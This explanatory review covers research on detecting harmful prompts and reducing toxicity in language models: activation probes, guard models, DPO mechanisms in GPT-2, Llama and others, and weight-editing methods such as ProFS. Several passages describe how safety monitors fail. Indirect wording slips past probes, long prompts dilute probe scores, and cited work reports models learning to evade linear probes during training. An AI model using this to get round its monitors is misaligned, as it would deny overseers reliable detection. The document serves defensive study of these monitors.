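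Any detector can catch more harmful prompts by flagging more prompts overall. Suppose detector A flags 60% of harmful prompts and 20% of harmless ones, while detector B flags 40% and 2%. A has the higher recall, but if we raise its threshold until it also flags only 2% of harmless prompts, its recall might fall to 30%, which would make B the better detector.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, applied this comparison to the model's own refusals. A chatbot that refuses a prompt has in effect flagged it, without extra computation. For each of 15 open models, they counted the harmless prompts that the model refused and set every detector's threshold to flag the same number of harmless prompts.

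The test set contained 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, all reworded to be misleading. Some harmful prompts had misspellings or slang, and others came with a persuasive justification. Some harmless prompts had a violent-sounding word added, as in a request for synonyms for "murder" in an essay. The typical model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32% of the harmful ones.

The main detector was Latent Guard, an existing method that compares a prompt's vector h with the average vectors μ of harmful and harmless training prompts:

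score = average over layers of [cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)]

The table gives the median results at the matched false-alarm rate.

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
| --- | --- |
| Latent Guard, at the end of the prompt | 23% |
| Classifier on word frequencies | 24% |
| Linear probe, at the end of the prompt | 31% |
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | 33% |
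| Neural-network probe, at the end of the prompt | 36% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, just before the answer | 44% |

On prompts similar to the training data, every activation-based detector had a nearly perfect ROC-AUC of at least 99.8%. But at the matched rate on reworded prompts, Latent Guard at the end of the prompt caught fewer harmful requests than the model refused on its own. The linear probe did about as well as a linear classifier that used only the text. The neural-network probe's lead over the model's refusals is not reliable, since the probe did clearly better in two models and clearly worse in two others.

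Latent Guard did best when it used the last token before the answer. Chat formats insert a few fixed tokens there to mark the start of the model's turn, and the model predicts the first word of its reply from the hidden state at the final one. A detector at this position might therefore pick up whether the model will refuse rather than whether the prompt is harmful.

To distinguish these possibilities, Mishra and colleagues took pairs of models and looked at the prompts that one refused and the other answered. For model A, let AUC_A be the chance that its detector scores a prompt that A refused above one that A answered, and define AUC_B in the same way for B. Their statistic is

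Π = AUC_A + AUC_B − 1

If the detectors measured only the harm in the text, each prompt would get the same score for both models. An AUC of 70% for A would then imply 30% for B, because their decisions are opposite, and Π would be zero. On a separate set of prompts, Latent Guard had a Π of 0.04 at the end of the prompt and 0.23 just before the answer, while the model's own probability of opening with a refusal had a Π of 0.45. Of the 38 detectors tested on the reworded prompts, every one that beat the refusals had a Π of at least 0.25. The best detectors therefore partly reflected the model's own decision, so they are poor at catching prompts that the model is fully willing to answer.

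Even the lead of 44% over 32% is partly an artefact of how refusals were counted. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. When they audited 135 replies to harmful prompts that they had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases. A detector therefore gets credit for catching prompts with which the model did not really comply.

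Activations had one clear advantage, which was in handling persuasive justifications. With 2,000 training examples of each kind, the linear probe scored 11 points of ROC-AUC higher on these than the linear classifier on sentence embeddings. The study also covered only simple detectors at single positions in the prompt. Anthropic's probe uses every token, including those in Claude's answer, and a guard model checks what it flags, so the study does not refute the case for that system. It does show that a probe needs to be compared, at the same false-alarm rate, with both a text classifier trained on the same examples and the model's own behaviour.

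Only the comparison with text classifiers applies to a forum that moderates comments, because the model does not have to answer them. The second comparison also matters for a chatbot that might write toxic replies, because a probe that flags prompts the model would have answered politely only adds false alarms.

### Changes of wording and topic

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests, keeping the purpose of each request fixed. Google's Gemma-4-31B complied at least once in eight tries with 340 of the indirect versions but only 12 of the blunt ones. Karne then set every detector's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts.

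A linear probe on Gemma's activations flagged 94% of the blunt requests and 43% of the indirect ones. Among the indirect requests, it flagged 67% of those Gemma refused but only 21% of those Gemma answered, where a warning would have been useful. Its ROC-AUC on the indirect requests was still 91%, so the usual measure barely reflected the problem. Guard models had the same weakness to varying degrees. Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of the refused requests and 4% of the answered ones. The best guard, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, flagged 63% of the refused requests and 55% of the answered ones.

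These detectors seem to respond mainly to blunt wording. Karne calculated the average change in the activations of another guard, Qwen3Guard, from indirect to blunt versions of a request. Adding this change to the guard's activations for indirect requests, without altering the text, raised the share of answered requests it flagged from 26% to 100%. Better training data can weaken this dependence. After fine-tuning on all three versions of both harmful and harmless requests, Qwen3Guard caught 89% of the answered requests it had not trained on, up from 24%.

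In Karne's test, combining detectors helped very little when the combined false-alarm rate also had to stay within 1%. Differences between the tests may explain why this seems to contradict Anthropic's experience. Anthropic trained its probe and guard for one narrow subject and applied them to both prompts and answers, whereas Karne used general-purpose detectors on prompts alone. Checking answers can help because any detector can miss an indirect request until the answer begins.

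Relying on blunt wording is probably less of a problem in toxicity detection, because insulting words are a large part of what makes a comment toxic. It would be a problem for detecting veiled hate, such as the statements in *ToxiGen*, which contain almost no slurs.

Changing the dataset can reduce a probe's accuracy even more than changing the wording. *False Sense of Security* trained classifiers on the last token's vector to separate one set of malicious prompts from ordinary instructions. With Llama-3.1-8B, one classifier was 99.4% accurate on new prompts from the same sources but recognised only 7.5% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench, a different dataset. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84–100% accurate on familiar sources, so testing on those sources can't show whether a classifier has learned to recognise harm or just common phrases.

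The researchers then had a language model replace the harmful content while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still labeled most of these harmless sentences malicious, with an accuracy of only 8–37%. Accuracy recovered to 83–100% when the researchers paraphrased the harmless sentences. Alarming words also caused errors. The classifiers flagged 40–80% of harmless requests that contained them, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process.

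The collapse on HarmBench may be partly due to thresholds, since a classifier can rank prompts reasonably well and still have the wrong cut-off for a new source. Each of these classifiers was also trained on only one malicious dataset. Fomin's probes, trained on many datasets at a time, still ranked prompts from new datasets fairly well. For toxicity, the corresponding test would train on Wikipedia comments and measure false alarms on another website.

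### Long texts

Probes can fail when prompts are long. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes for Google's Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest linear probe, which averaged its score over all tokens of the prompt, missed 13.7% of harmful requests in short prompts and 99.1% in very long ones.

Averaging the token scores explains most of this. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 5, and a user puts it in 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that each score −2. The average is −1.999, almost the same as for the code alone. Using the highest token score instead avoids this dilution, but among so many tokens, a few are likely to score high by chance. One probe that used the highest score missed none of the long harmful prompts but flagged 82% of the long harmless ones.

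The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages. It missed 3.0% of the long harmful prompts and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless ones, although all its training prompts were short. Training on long prompts also worked, but it required 22 times the resources. Anthropic's moving average should also resist dilution because it depends mainly on recent tokens.

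Google's researchers also combined a probe with a language model, passing the 8% of prompts about which the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either detector alone, though the estimates were uncertain enough that this gain might be due to chance. It was certainly cheaper, costing about a fiftieth as much as using Flash on every prompt.

Detectors that use only the last token also have trouble with long prompts. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) examined a detector that compares a prompt's last-token vectors with those of 50 allowed and 50 forbidden examples. On AEGIS 2.0, its ROC-AUC fell from 74.2% for prompts of up to 256 tokens to 55.4% for prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, which is close to guessing. One reason is that last-token vectors shift as a text gets longer, so those of long prompts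 are far from those of all the short examples.

Using longer examples for longer prompts raised the score to 72.2%. Scoring the prompt at every 256th token and averaging the two highest results raised it further, to 82.8%. This is higher than the original score on short prompts, perhaps because the long harmful prompts in AEGIS 2.0 are harmful throughout and offer more evidence. An unmodified text-embedding model that used only the first 256 tokens reached 76–81% on the long prompts. These prompts therefore don't test whether a detector can find one hateful sentence in a long document. Most online comments are short, but a toxicity probe for chatbot answers or long articles would need this ability.

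### Training a model against its own toxicity probe

A probe can also help train the model it monitors, but this training could change the model's activations so that the probe no longer detects the toxic text the model still produces. Wehner and Fritz examined this in experiments with Gemma-3-1B, where DPO on pairs chosen by a probe reduced toxic replies from 23% to 14%.

They trained each probe on 500 replies, using layer-20 activations averaged over the tokens of each reply. They chose the DPO pairs with a single probe, the average of ten probes, or a text classifier. After DPO, they measured the ROC-AUC of three kinds of probe: those used to choose the pairs, those trained before DPO but not used in it, and new ones trained on the changed model's activations.

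| Source of the DPO pairs | Toxic replies | Probes used for DPO | Held-out probes | New probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 86.6% | 77.0% |
| One probe | 14% | 97.7% | 93.8% | 92.6% |
| Ten probes | 15% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.2% |

Toxicity remained easy to detect after training with probes but became harder to detect after training with the text classifier. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was about 37 in all three cases, so training with probes harmed the model's general abilities no more than training with the classifier did.

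Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO with a probe favors preserving the features that the probe uses. This is doubtful, because neither the probe's score nor the classifier's enters the DPO loss. The difference may come from which replies each method selected, or from chance. If the AUCs come from the same 100 test replies as the toxicity rates, only about 11 of the classifier-trained model's replies were toxic, and an AUC of 77% based on so few has a standard error of roughly nine points. Those replies may also have been milder than the ones that training removed, and therefore harder for any probe to detect.

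Another experiment put the probe directly into the loss. Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model to predict toxic comments and added the probe's estimate of toxicity as a penalty:

L = L_prediction + λ × p_probe

With a probe-based penalty, training can lower the loss by moving the activations away from the probe's direction, whether or not the text improves. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, and the penalty reduced this only to 35%. The original probe's AUC was 97.4% without the penalty and 94.2% with it, while a retrained probe reached 97.3%. The penalty therefore seems to have changed the activations enough to weaken the original probe slightly, but the retrained probe could still detect toxicity about as well.

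Stronger training pressure could have a larger effect. Wehner and Fritz cite work by Gupta and Jenner in which models learned to evade linear probes during reinforcement learning, although probes that use attention or the highest-scoring token were harder to evade. Wehner and Fritz can't tell from their own experiments whether DPO removed the internal causes of toxic text or only stopped the model from expressing them.

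Wehner and Fritz trained ten probes on different samples of 500 replies, and the average cosine similarity between the probes' directions was only 0.25. Unrelated directions in a space of this size would have a cosine close to zero, so the probes' directions are related. But they still differ substantially, so none of them can be treated as the single direction that represents toxicity in the model.

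## Toxic vectors in GPT-2 and what preference training does to them

Lee and colleagues used their Jigsaw toxicity probe to help locate the parts of GPT-2 medium that produce toxic words, then examined the same parts after training the model with DPO. DPO more than halved the toxicity of the model's text but left its toxic value vectors almost unchanged, so they concluded that DPO bypasses these vectors instead of removing them. A later study, co-authored by Lee, found that the change in these vectors' activations explains only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect.

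### Value vectors that promote insults

The probe classified each comment from the average of its token vectors in the last layer. It was correct on 94% of held-out comments, but most Jigsaw comments are clean, so labelling every comment clean would also give high accuracy. Lee and colleagues then measured the cosine similarity between the probe's direction w and each of the model's 98,304 value vectors, and kept the 128 most similar.

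The value vector most similar to the probe belongs to neuron 770 in layer 19 and promotes swearwords along with "garbage" and "trash". Others are more specialised. One in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", one in layer 16 promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward", and another in layer 19 promotes sexual words.

To summarise the 128 vectors, Lee and colleagues used singular value decomposition (SVD). It first finds the direction u of length one that maximises

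(v₁ · u)² + (v₂ · u)² + … + (v₁₂₈ · u)²

and then looks for the best direction at right angles to the first, and so on. For the two vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), the sum is 18 along (1, 0) and 2 along (0, 1), so the first direction accounts for 90% of the total. In GPT-2, the first direction promotes general abuse. The second and third promote sexual words, and the third is mostly about women, which Lee and colleagues put down to the dataset and the model.

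### Subtracting a toxic vector

Lee and colleagues checked that these vectors affect what GPT-2 writes by subtracting a multiple of one vector from the last layer's residual stream at every step. They used the 1,199 challenge prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* and scored the results with Perspective. A larger multiple removes more toxicity but degrades the model's output more, so they chose multiples that raised perplexity about as much as DPO did. F1 here measures the word overlap between the model's continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences and the real continuations.

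| Intervention | Toxicity | Perplexity | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.193 |
| Subtract the probe's direction | 0.245 | 23.56 | 0.193 |
| Subtract neuron 770's value vector | 0.305 | 23.30 | 0.192 |
| Subtract the first SVD direction | 0.268 | 23.48 | 0.193 |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 | 0.195 |

GPT-2 normally continues "You are such a piece of" with a swearword. After the subtraction of neuron 770's vector, it continues with "work".

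Subtracting a toxic vector v after the last layer confirms that v promotes toxic words, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 relies on v to generate them. After that layer, the model does almost nothing except convert its hidden state into word probabilities. Leaving aside a final rescaling, subtracting αv lowers each word's score by α(e · v), where e is the word's embedding, so the scores of the words that v promotes most fall most. The intervention therefore works like a soft ban on a list of swearwords. The experiment also doesn't include a random vector of the same length for comparison.

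In a second test, Lee and colleagues took 295 prompts that made GPT-2 produce one swearword, and calculated the probability of that word from the residual stream after each attention and MLP block. The largest increases all came from MLP blocks. After DPO, these blocks raised the word's probability far less.

### What changes after DPO

Lee and colleagues made 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences for DPO training. They generated the clean continuations with GPT-2, always choosing the most likely token. They generated the toxic ones with PPLM, which used the probe to push GPT-2's activations towards toxicity. Because they used the same probe to generate the toxic examples and to identify the toxic vectors, the experiment may overstate how closely DPO's effect follows the probe's direction.

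Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. Every parameter vector in the trained model, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, but the average activations of the leading toxic neurons fell. Small changes in many vectors can add up, and two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.99 differ by about 14% of that length.

Lee and colleagues explain the drop in terms of the region of vectors that activate each neuron, an idea they took from Balestriero and colleagues' work on splines. DPO adds an offset δ to the residual stream that moves a token's vector x out of a toxic neuron's region. Suppose the neuron's key vector k is (1, 0) and x is (0.5, 2), so that k · x = 0.5. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, turns this into an activation of 0.35. If earlier layers add δ = (−0.8, 0), the dot product becomes −0.3 and the activation −0.11.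 The neuron stops promoting its toxic words, although its key and value vectors haven't changed. In layer 19, the vectors for the test prompts shifted in a consistent direction after DPO, and fewer of them activated neuron 770.

The offset comes from many tiny changes in earlier MLP blocks. Most of the value vectors there moved in the direction opposite to δ, but they still push the output along δ because GELU gives inactive neurons a small negative activation, which reverses the direction of what they add. For example, if 50,000 inactive neurons each have an activation of −0.1, and each value vector moves by 0.0002 against δ, together they add 50,000 × 0.1 × 0.0002 = 1 unit along δ. No single weight has to change much, which helps the model keep its other abilities.

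Lee and colleagues also showed that the change is reversible, as one would expect if the toxic vectors are still there. Wehner and Fritz found that new probes could still detect toxicity in Gemma after DPO. This also suggests that DPO leaves the source of toxic text in place, although a model can represent toxicity without being inclined to write toxic text.

### Patching the toxic neurons

A drop in the toxic neurons' activations doesn't prove that the drop made the text less toxic. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024, revised 2025), Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested whether it did with activation patching. This method copies chosen activations from one model into another and changes nothing else, so any change in the output comes from the copied activations.

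They took the 256 neurons whose value vectors were most similar to a toxicity probe, and gave them in the untreated model the average activations they had after DPO. They averaged over 20 generated tokens for each of the 1,199 prompts. The share of DPO's effect that these neurons explain is

(untreated score − patched score) / (untreated score − DPO score)

For GPT-2 medium, this is (0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210) = 24%.

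| Model | Untreated | Toxic neurons patched | DPO | Share explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

The scores come from Detoxify, so they are not comparable with Lee and colleagues' Perspective scores. Yang and colleagues also tried a stricter definition, counting a neuron as toxic only if GPT-4o found a toxic word among the ten words it promoted most. That left 59 neurons in GPT-2, which accounted for 20% of the effect, and between 3 and 14 in the other models, which accounted for at most 2%.

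These percentages are only a rough guide, because the effects of different neurons aren't additive. In Mistral, patching the 256 neurons lowered toxicity to 0.455, while patching about 71,000 toxic-aligned, positively active neurons lowered it only to 0.502. A set of neurons that has little effect alone might have more once other activations have also shifted. Still, the results rule out the simplest version of the first account, in which reducing the activation of toxic neurons is enough to produce DPO's effect.

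### Four groups of neurons

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues measured each neuron's contribution along the probe's direction, w. With w scaled to length one, this contribution is m(v · w), where m is the neuron's average activation and v is its value vector. It can fall in four ways, depending on whether v points towards or away from toxicity and whether m was positive or negative before DPO. The example below uses made-up activations, but the last two columns give each group's actual share of the neurons whose contribution fell.

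| Value vector and activation | v · w | Activation before and after DPO | Contribution before and after DPO | GPT-2 | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic, positive | 0.5 | 2.0 → 1.6 | 1.0 → 0.8 | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Toxic, negative | 0.5 | −0.10 → −0.14 | −0.05 → −0.07 | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Anti-toxic, positive | −0.5 | 2.0 → 2.4 | −1.0 → −1.2 | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Anti-toxic, negative | −0.5 | −0.10 → −0.06 | 0.05 → 0.03 | 50.9% | 25.5% |

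An anti-toxic value vector lowers the probability of toxic words when its activation is positive. The words promoted by the sign-reversed vector often include swearwords. When the activation is negative, the original vector slightly promotes those words, so moving the activation closer to zero reduces toxicity. Lee and colleagues had considered only neurons like those in the first row.

In Llama, Gemma and Mistral, the four groups reduce to two. These models have gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation is SiLU(g · x) × (u · x). Reversing the signs of both u and the value vector v leaves the neuron's output unchanged but turns a toxic vector with a positive activation into an anti-toxic one with a negative activation, so the choice between these two labels is arbitrary. This explains why these two groups are almost equal in all three models, at 29.7% and 29.8% in Mistral, for example. The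 two meaningful groups are neurons that pushed towards toxicity and push less after preference training, and neurons that pushed against it and push harder after training. In GPT-2, which has no gates, all four groups are distinct.

Yang and colleagues then patched all four groups in the untreated models. Toxicity fell to 0.139 in GPT-2 and 0.138 in Mistral, well below their scores after DPO. It fell to 0.278 in Llama and 0.260 in Gemma, slightly above their scores after DPO. In GPT-2, patching only the toxic neurons with positive activations and the anti-toxic neurons with negative activations reduced toxicity to 0.216, nearly all of DPO's effect. So in GPT-2, the model that Lee and colleagues studied, most of the reduction can come from neurons that push towards toxicity less than they did before DPO, but this takes tens of thousands of neurons instead of 128.

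The test strongly favours the four groups, however, because Yang and colleagues selected neurons that lowered their contribution to toxicity after DPO. Only 52% to 58% of neurons did this, and the rest raised their contribution. Suppose DPO moved 100 neurons by one unit each, 52 away from toxicity and 48 towards it, for a net change of four units. Copying only the 52 helpful moves would produce a change of 52 units, 13 times as large, even if nearly all the moves were random. Patching the other neurons raised GPT-2's toxicity to 0.853.

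Because the value vectors barely changed, a toxic-aligned neuron can lower its contribution along the probe's direction only if its activation falls, and an anti-toxic neuron only if its activation rises. The direction in which each group's activations moved is therefore not a separate finding. However, the patching shows that the sum of many small changes along the probe's direction affects how toxic the text is.

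Randomness seems to account for much of the change in individual neurons. Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation between the change in a neuron's activation and its similarity to the probe (0.001 to 0.004), and they call the changes largely random. (ProFS, a method that edits weights, builds on a similar idea and works like a denoised DPO step.)

Another of their results suggests the same. When they replaced the probe with the first three SVD directions, 74.7% of GPT-2's value vectors pointed towards toxicity along at least one direction and away from it along another. They took this as a sign that toxicity is too complicated for their four groups. But a vector unrelated to toxicity would have a random sign along each direction, so 75% of such vectors would have mixed signs by chance. Most value vectors may have nothing to do with toxicity, and "toxic" and "anti-toxic" may be poor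 descriptions of what they do.

The size of the changes is less random than their direction. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, repeated the DPO training with Lee and colleagues' data. Activations changed most in neurons whose value vectors pointed most strongly towards or away from toxicity, and changed little in neutral neurons. This is compatible with a correlation near zero. If neurons with similarities of −1, 0 and 1 changed by 2, 0 and 2, the correlation would be zero even though the size of the change depended on the similarity. Strongly aligned neurons may also react more to toxic text in any case, so that any change to the model affects them more.

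The evidence therefore supports parts of the first account. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues confirmed that key and value vectors after DPO have a cosine similarity close to one with their versions before it. The 256 toxic neurons in GPT-2 also explain 24% of the effect, although they make up only 0.26% of all its neurons. The explanation that a token leaves a toxic region applies to fewer of these neurons. Most of the 100 neurons closest to the probe already had slightly negative average activations before DPO, so on average there was no active region for the token to leave.

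### An edit that imitates DPO

If DPO works through many small shifts along one direction, similar shifts made without training should produce the same result. Yang and colleagues tried this by selecting the 55% of neurons in each group most similar to the probe and changing their activations by 1%. They multiplied an activation by 0.99 if the neuron pushed towards toxicity and by 1.01 if it pushed against it. In the earlier example, the four activations would become 1.98, −0.101, 2.02 and −0.099. The edit requires a probe, but not preference pairs or a model trained with DPO.

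| Model | Toxicity, DPO | Toxicity, edit | F1, untreated | F1, DPO | F1, edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.195 | 0.183 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.196 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.245 | 0.216 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.210 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.191 | 0.125 | 0.221 | 0.223 | 0.202 |

The edit clearly beats DPO at reducing toxicity in Mistral, beats it by less in Gemma, and is about level with it in GPT-2 and Llama. It also beats a second DPO score that Yang and colleagues give for Mistral, 0.221. They say that the edit outperforms DPO with only a slight loss of F1, but the loss ranges from 5% in GPT-2 to 13% in Llama, while DPO loses at most 2%. Editing 80% of the neurons cuts Llama's toxicity to 0.045 but lowers F1 further, to 0.186.

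The edit does better than DPO on perplexity. Yang and colleagues report the logarithm of perplexity, which makes the damage from their DPO training look smaller. Converting back shows that Llama's perplexity rose from about 7 to 15 with DPO and hardly changed with the edit. Perplexity and F1 can disagree because perplexity measures how well the model predicts text that people wrote, while F1 depends on what the model writes itself, so an edit might preserve perplexity and still make the model's own text worse. The doubling of Llama's perplexity also suggests that better DPO training might have compared more favourably with the edit.

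The edit's success is limited evidence about how DPO works, because many interventions reduce toxicity. Subtracting the probe's direction is one of them, and its success doesn't prove that DPO does the same. The edit also makes every selected neuron push the same way, whereas DPO moved nearly half of all neurons towards toxicity.

Yang and colleagues also tried replacing the probe with the average embedding of five swearwords minus the average embedding of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". With the same settings, this direction reduced toxicity to between 0.239 and 0.318, usually a somewhat smaller reduction than DPO achieved. Ten words worked nearly as well as a probe trained on half a million comments, so much of the toxicity in these tests is probably profanity, which Detoxify scores as toxic whatever the tone. The results may not apply to veiled insults that use ordinary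 words.

### Early and late layers

A change can involve tens of thousands of neurons and still be simple in the residual stream, where all their contributions add up. Raina (2025), in *D-STEER*, argues that DPO amounts to steering the model along a few directions, and that a single direction dominates in the upper layers. For one choice between a preferred token and a rejected one, the argument is straightforward. The difference between their log-probabilities is

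log p(y⁺) − log p(y⁻) = (e₊ − e₋) · h

where h is the final vector and e₊ and e₋ are the vectors that convert it into scores for the two tokens. The quickest way to raise this difference is to move h along e₊ − e₋.

*MetaSteer* (2026) points out that this doesn't guarantee a common direction for all examples, because each pair of tokens has its own. Suppose the three entries of a vector stand for profanity, work and animals. Preferring "work" to a swearword gives the direction (−1, 1, 0), and preferring "cow" gives (−1, 0, 1). Both directions reduce profanity, but their cosine similarity is 0.5. Averaged over thousands of such pairs, the differences between the polite words would partly cancel, while the shift away from profanity would remain. This may be why DPO on toxic pairs produces a consistent offset. DPO on more varied preferences might not.

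It is less clear which layers create DPO's offset. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues found that DPO changes the weights of later layers more than those of earlier ones, though it spreads its changes over many layers and tokens. Their method, REPO, trains the model until a small classifier can no longer tell the vectors of toxic continuations from those of clean ones. REPO concentrates its changes in later layers and on the toxic tokens. It reduced GPT-2 medium's toxicity from 0.513 to 0.206, slightly lower than the 0.224 reached with DPO. Reducing toxicity therefore doesn't require changes as diffuse as DPO's, which result from how it trains the model.

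Lee and colleagues suspect the cause is the part of the DPO loss that keeps the model close to its starting point. They cite an earlier study in which ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic tasks mostly added "wrappers" in late layers.

Even if the largest changes are in late layers, those changes may not work by themselves. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, combined the early layers of a base model with the late layers of its instruction-tuned version, and vice versa, in five pairs of models. At the first token on which the two versions disagreed, Zhou measured how much switching to the tuned late layers raised the odds of the tuned model's token relative to the base model's. The switch multiplied those odds by about 2 with the base model's early layers and by about 11 with the tuned early layers, so the effect of the late changes depended heavily on changes in the early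 layers.

Zhou also tested successive versions of Tulu, a family of models built on Llama-3.1-8B. The dependence on earlier layers was 0.46 logits after supervised fine-tuning and 1.73 after DPO. An increase of one logit multiplies the odds by 2.7. A Llama fine-tuned only on mathematics showed no such dependence. This pattern fits Lee and colleagues' account, in which an offset builds up across layers, but the models differ in data and training history as well as method, and none of the experiments measured toxicity.

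Work on unlearning offers some more direct support. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that an approach like RMU, which pushes the vectors of unwanted text towards a random direction, works poorly for toxicity. The paper attributes this to toxicity being distributed across layers and proposes an objective that covers several of them.

Refusals of harmful requests show a different pattern. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. For each block, they measured how much its output favoured words of refusal over words of compliance, and how much stronger this effect was for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. Linear probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models, and post-training didn't generally make it easier to detect. But the MLP blocks' push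 towards refusal increased in all 18 pairs. The last quarter of the layers supplied 23% of the positive push in the typical base model and 64% in the typical tuned one.

Part of that shift may come from the measurement, since Weng and colleagues gave only the tuned models a chat format. With identical inputs, the push towards refusal still grew in all six pairs they tested, but its distribution over the layers varied. A refusal also usually begins with one of a few stock phrases, which late layers can promote directly, whereas avoiding toxic words requires a different choice in every sentence.

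The strongest evidence against a thinly spread mechanism comes from *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), by Orgad, Wei and colleagues, including Martin Wattenberg, who worked with Lee on the first GPT-2 study. They looked for weights that support harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. Zeroing 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion) greatly reduced harmful answers, even when the model could not refuse. Most other abilities survived, though the models followed instructions less well and refused too often.

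This separation was much clearer in safety-trained models than in base models. In successive versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, it extended beyond refusal only from the DPO stage onwards. DPO may therefore not only cover up an ability but also change how the model organises it.

The two sets of results can both be true. Yang and colleagues studied which activations carry DPO's effect, while Orgad and colleagues studied which weights are necessary for harmful answers. A small set of weights can be necessary even if DPO spreads its changes over the whole network. Orgad and colleagues included hate speech among their types of harm, but their main score is higher for specific, relevant answers to harmful requests. Text can be insulting without giving such an answer, so whether an equally small set of weights is necessary for toxic text remains an open question.

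## Removing toxic directions from the weights

DPO needs thousands of training examples and spreads its effect over so many weights that the change is hard to trace. A more direct approach is to calculate which part of the weights promotes toxic text and remove it. The edit happens once, and the edited model runs as fast as the original. ProFS removes a toxic subspace from the MLP blocks, AurA weakens neurons that respond to toxic text, and EigenShift edits the matrix that turns the final vector into scores for the next token.

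### How ProFS works

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, introduced ProFS, short for "projection filter for subspaces". It starts from pairs of sentences, one toxic and one clean. They took their pairs from Lee and colleagues' DPO data, in which both sentences continue the same opening. For a given layer, let each row of the matrix X_toxic be the vector of one toxic sentence, and let the same row of X_clean be the vector of its clean partner. The method first subtracts one matrix from the other:

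T₀ = X_toxic − X_clean

The second step is centring. Let μ be the average of the clean vectors. ProFS erases the direction of μ from every row:

T = T₀(I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖²)

SVD then finds the directions v₁ to v_k along which the rows of T are largest. Together they give the projection P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_kv_kᵀ, and the edit is

W ← (I − P)W

where the columns of W are the MLP block's value vectors. Every value vector loses its part along v₁ to v_k. Since the block's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, the output loses that part too, for every token and every text. Attention blocks and the unedited earlier layers can still add to the residual stream along these directions, so the edit doesn't remove toxicity from the stream completely.

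In layer 14 of GPT-2 medium, the first direction promotes strong swearwords, and the second promotes words such as "damn", "kinda" and "stupid". The third and fourth seem to concern disclaimers and world politics. Uppaal and colleagues therefore removed only two directions per layer from layers 15 to 24 of GPT-2, but ten per layer from larger models. They warn that a poor choice of directions can badly damage a model.

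*Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) presents GLOSS, a method meant to make this choice more reliable. GLOSS collects candidate directions from every layer, scores each by how many toxic words it promotes, and combines the best into one subspace for the whole model. The scoring should exclude directions for politics, but it may also exclude directions for veiled insults, which use ordinary words.

### The factor model and the first DPO step

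Uppaal and colleagues justify the procedure with a model from factor analysis, a branch of statistics that explains many measurements by a few hidden causes. They assume that the two vectors in a pair have the form

x_toxic = aμ + Bf + Cg + noise

x_clean = a′μ + Cg + noise

The columns of B are toxic directions, and those of C are directions for the subject matter. The lists f and g contain the amount of each direction present, and a and a′ are numbers. Subtraction cancels Cg because both sentences are supposed to share a subject. Centring then removes the remaining (a − a′)μ. This leaves Bf plus noise, from which SVD recovers the main directions of B.

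In practice, the subject matter of a toxic sentence and its clean partner cancels only partly, because the two can differ in topic. In one pair, the clean sentence goes on to describe a short film, while the toxic one mentions a dumpster fire. Such differences may produce the directions for disclaimers and politics.

The model also predicts how many pairs ProFS needs. For one toxic direction and random noise, the error in the recovered direction is at most a constant times (1/√N + 1/√D), where N is the number of pairs and D is the length of the vectors. The table shows this sum for D = 1,024 beside the toxicity that Uppaal and colleagues measured in GPT-2 medium. Toxicity is the average Detoxify score on the challenge prompts, which is 48.0% for the untreated model.

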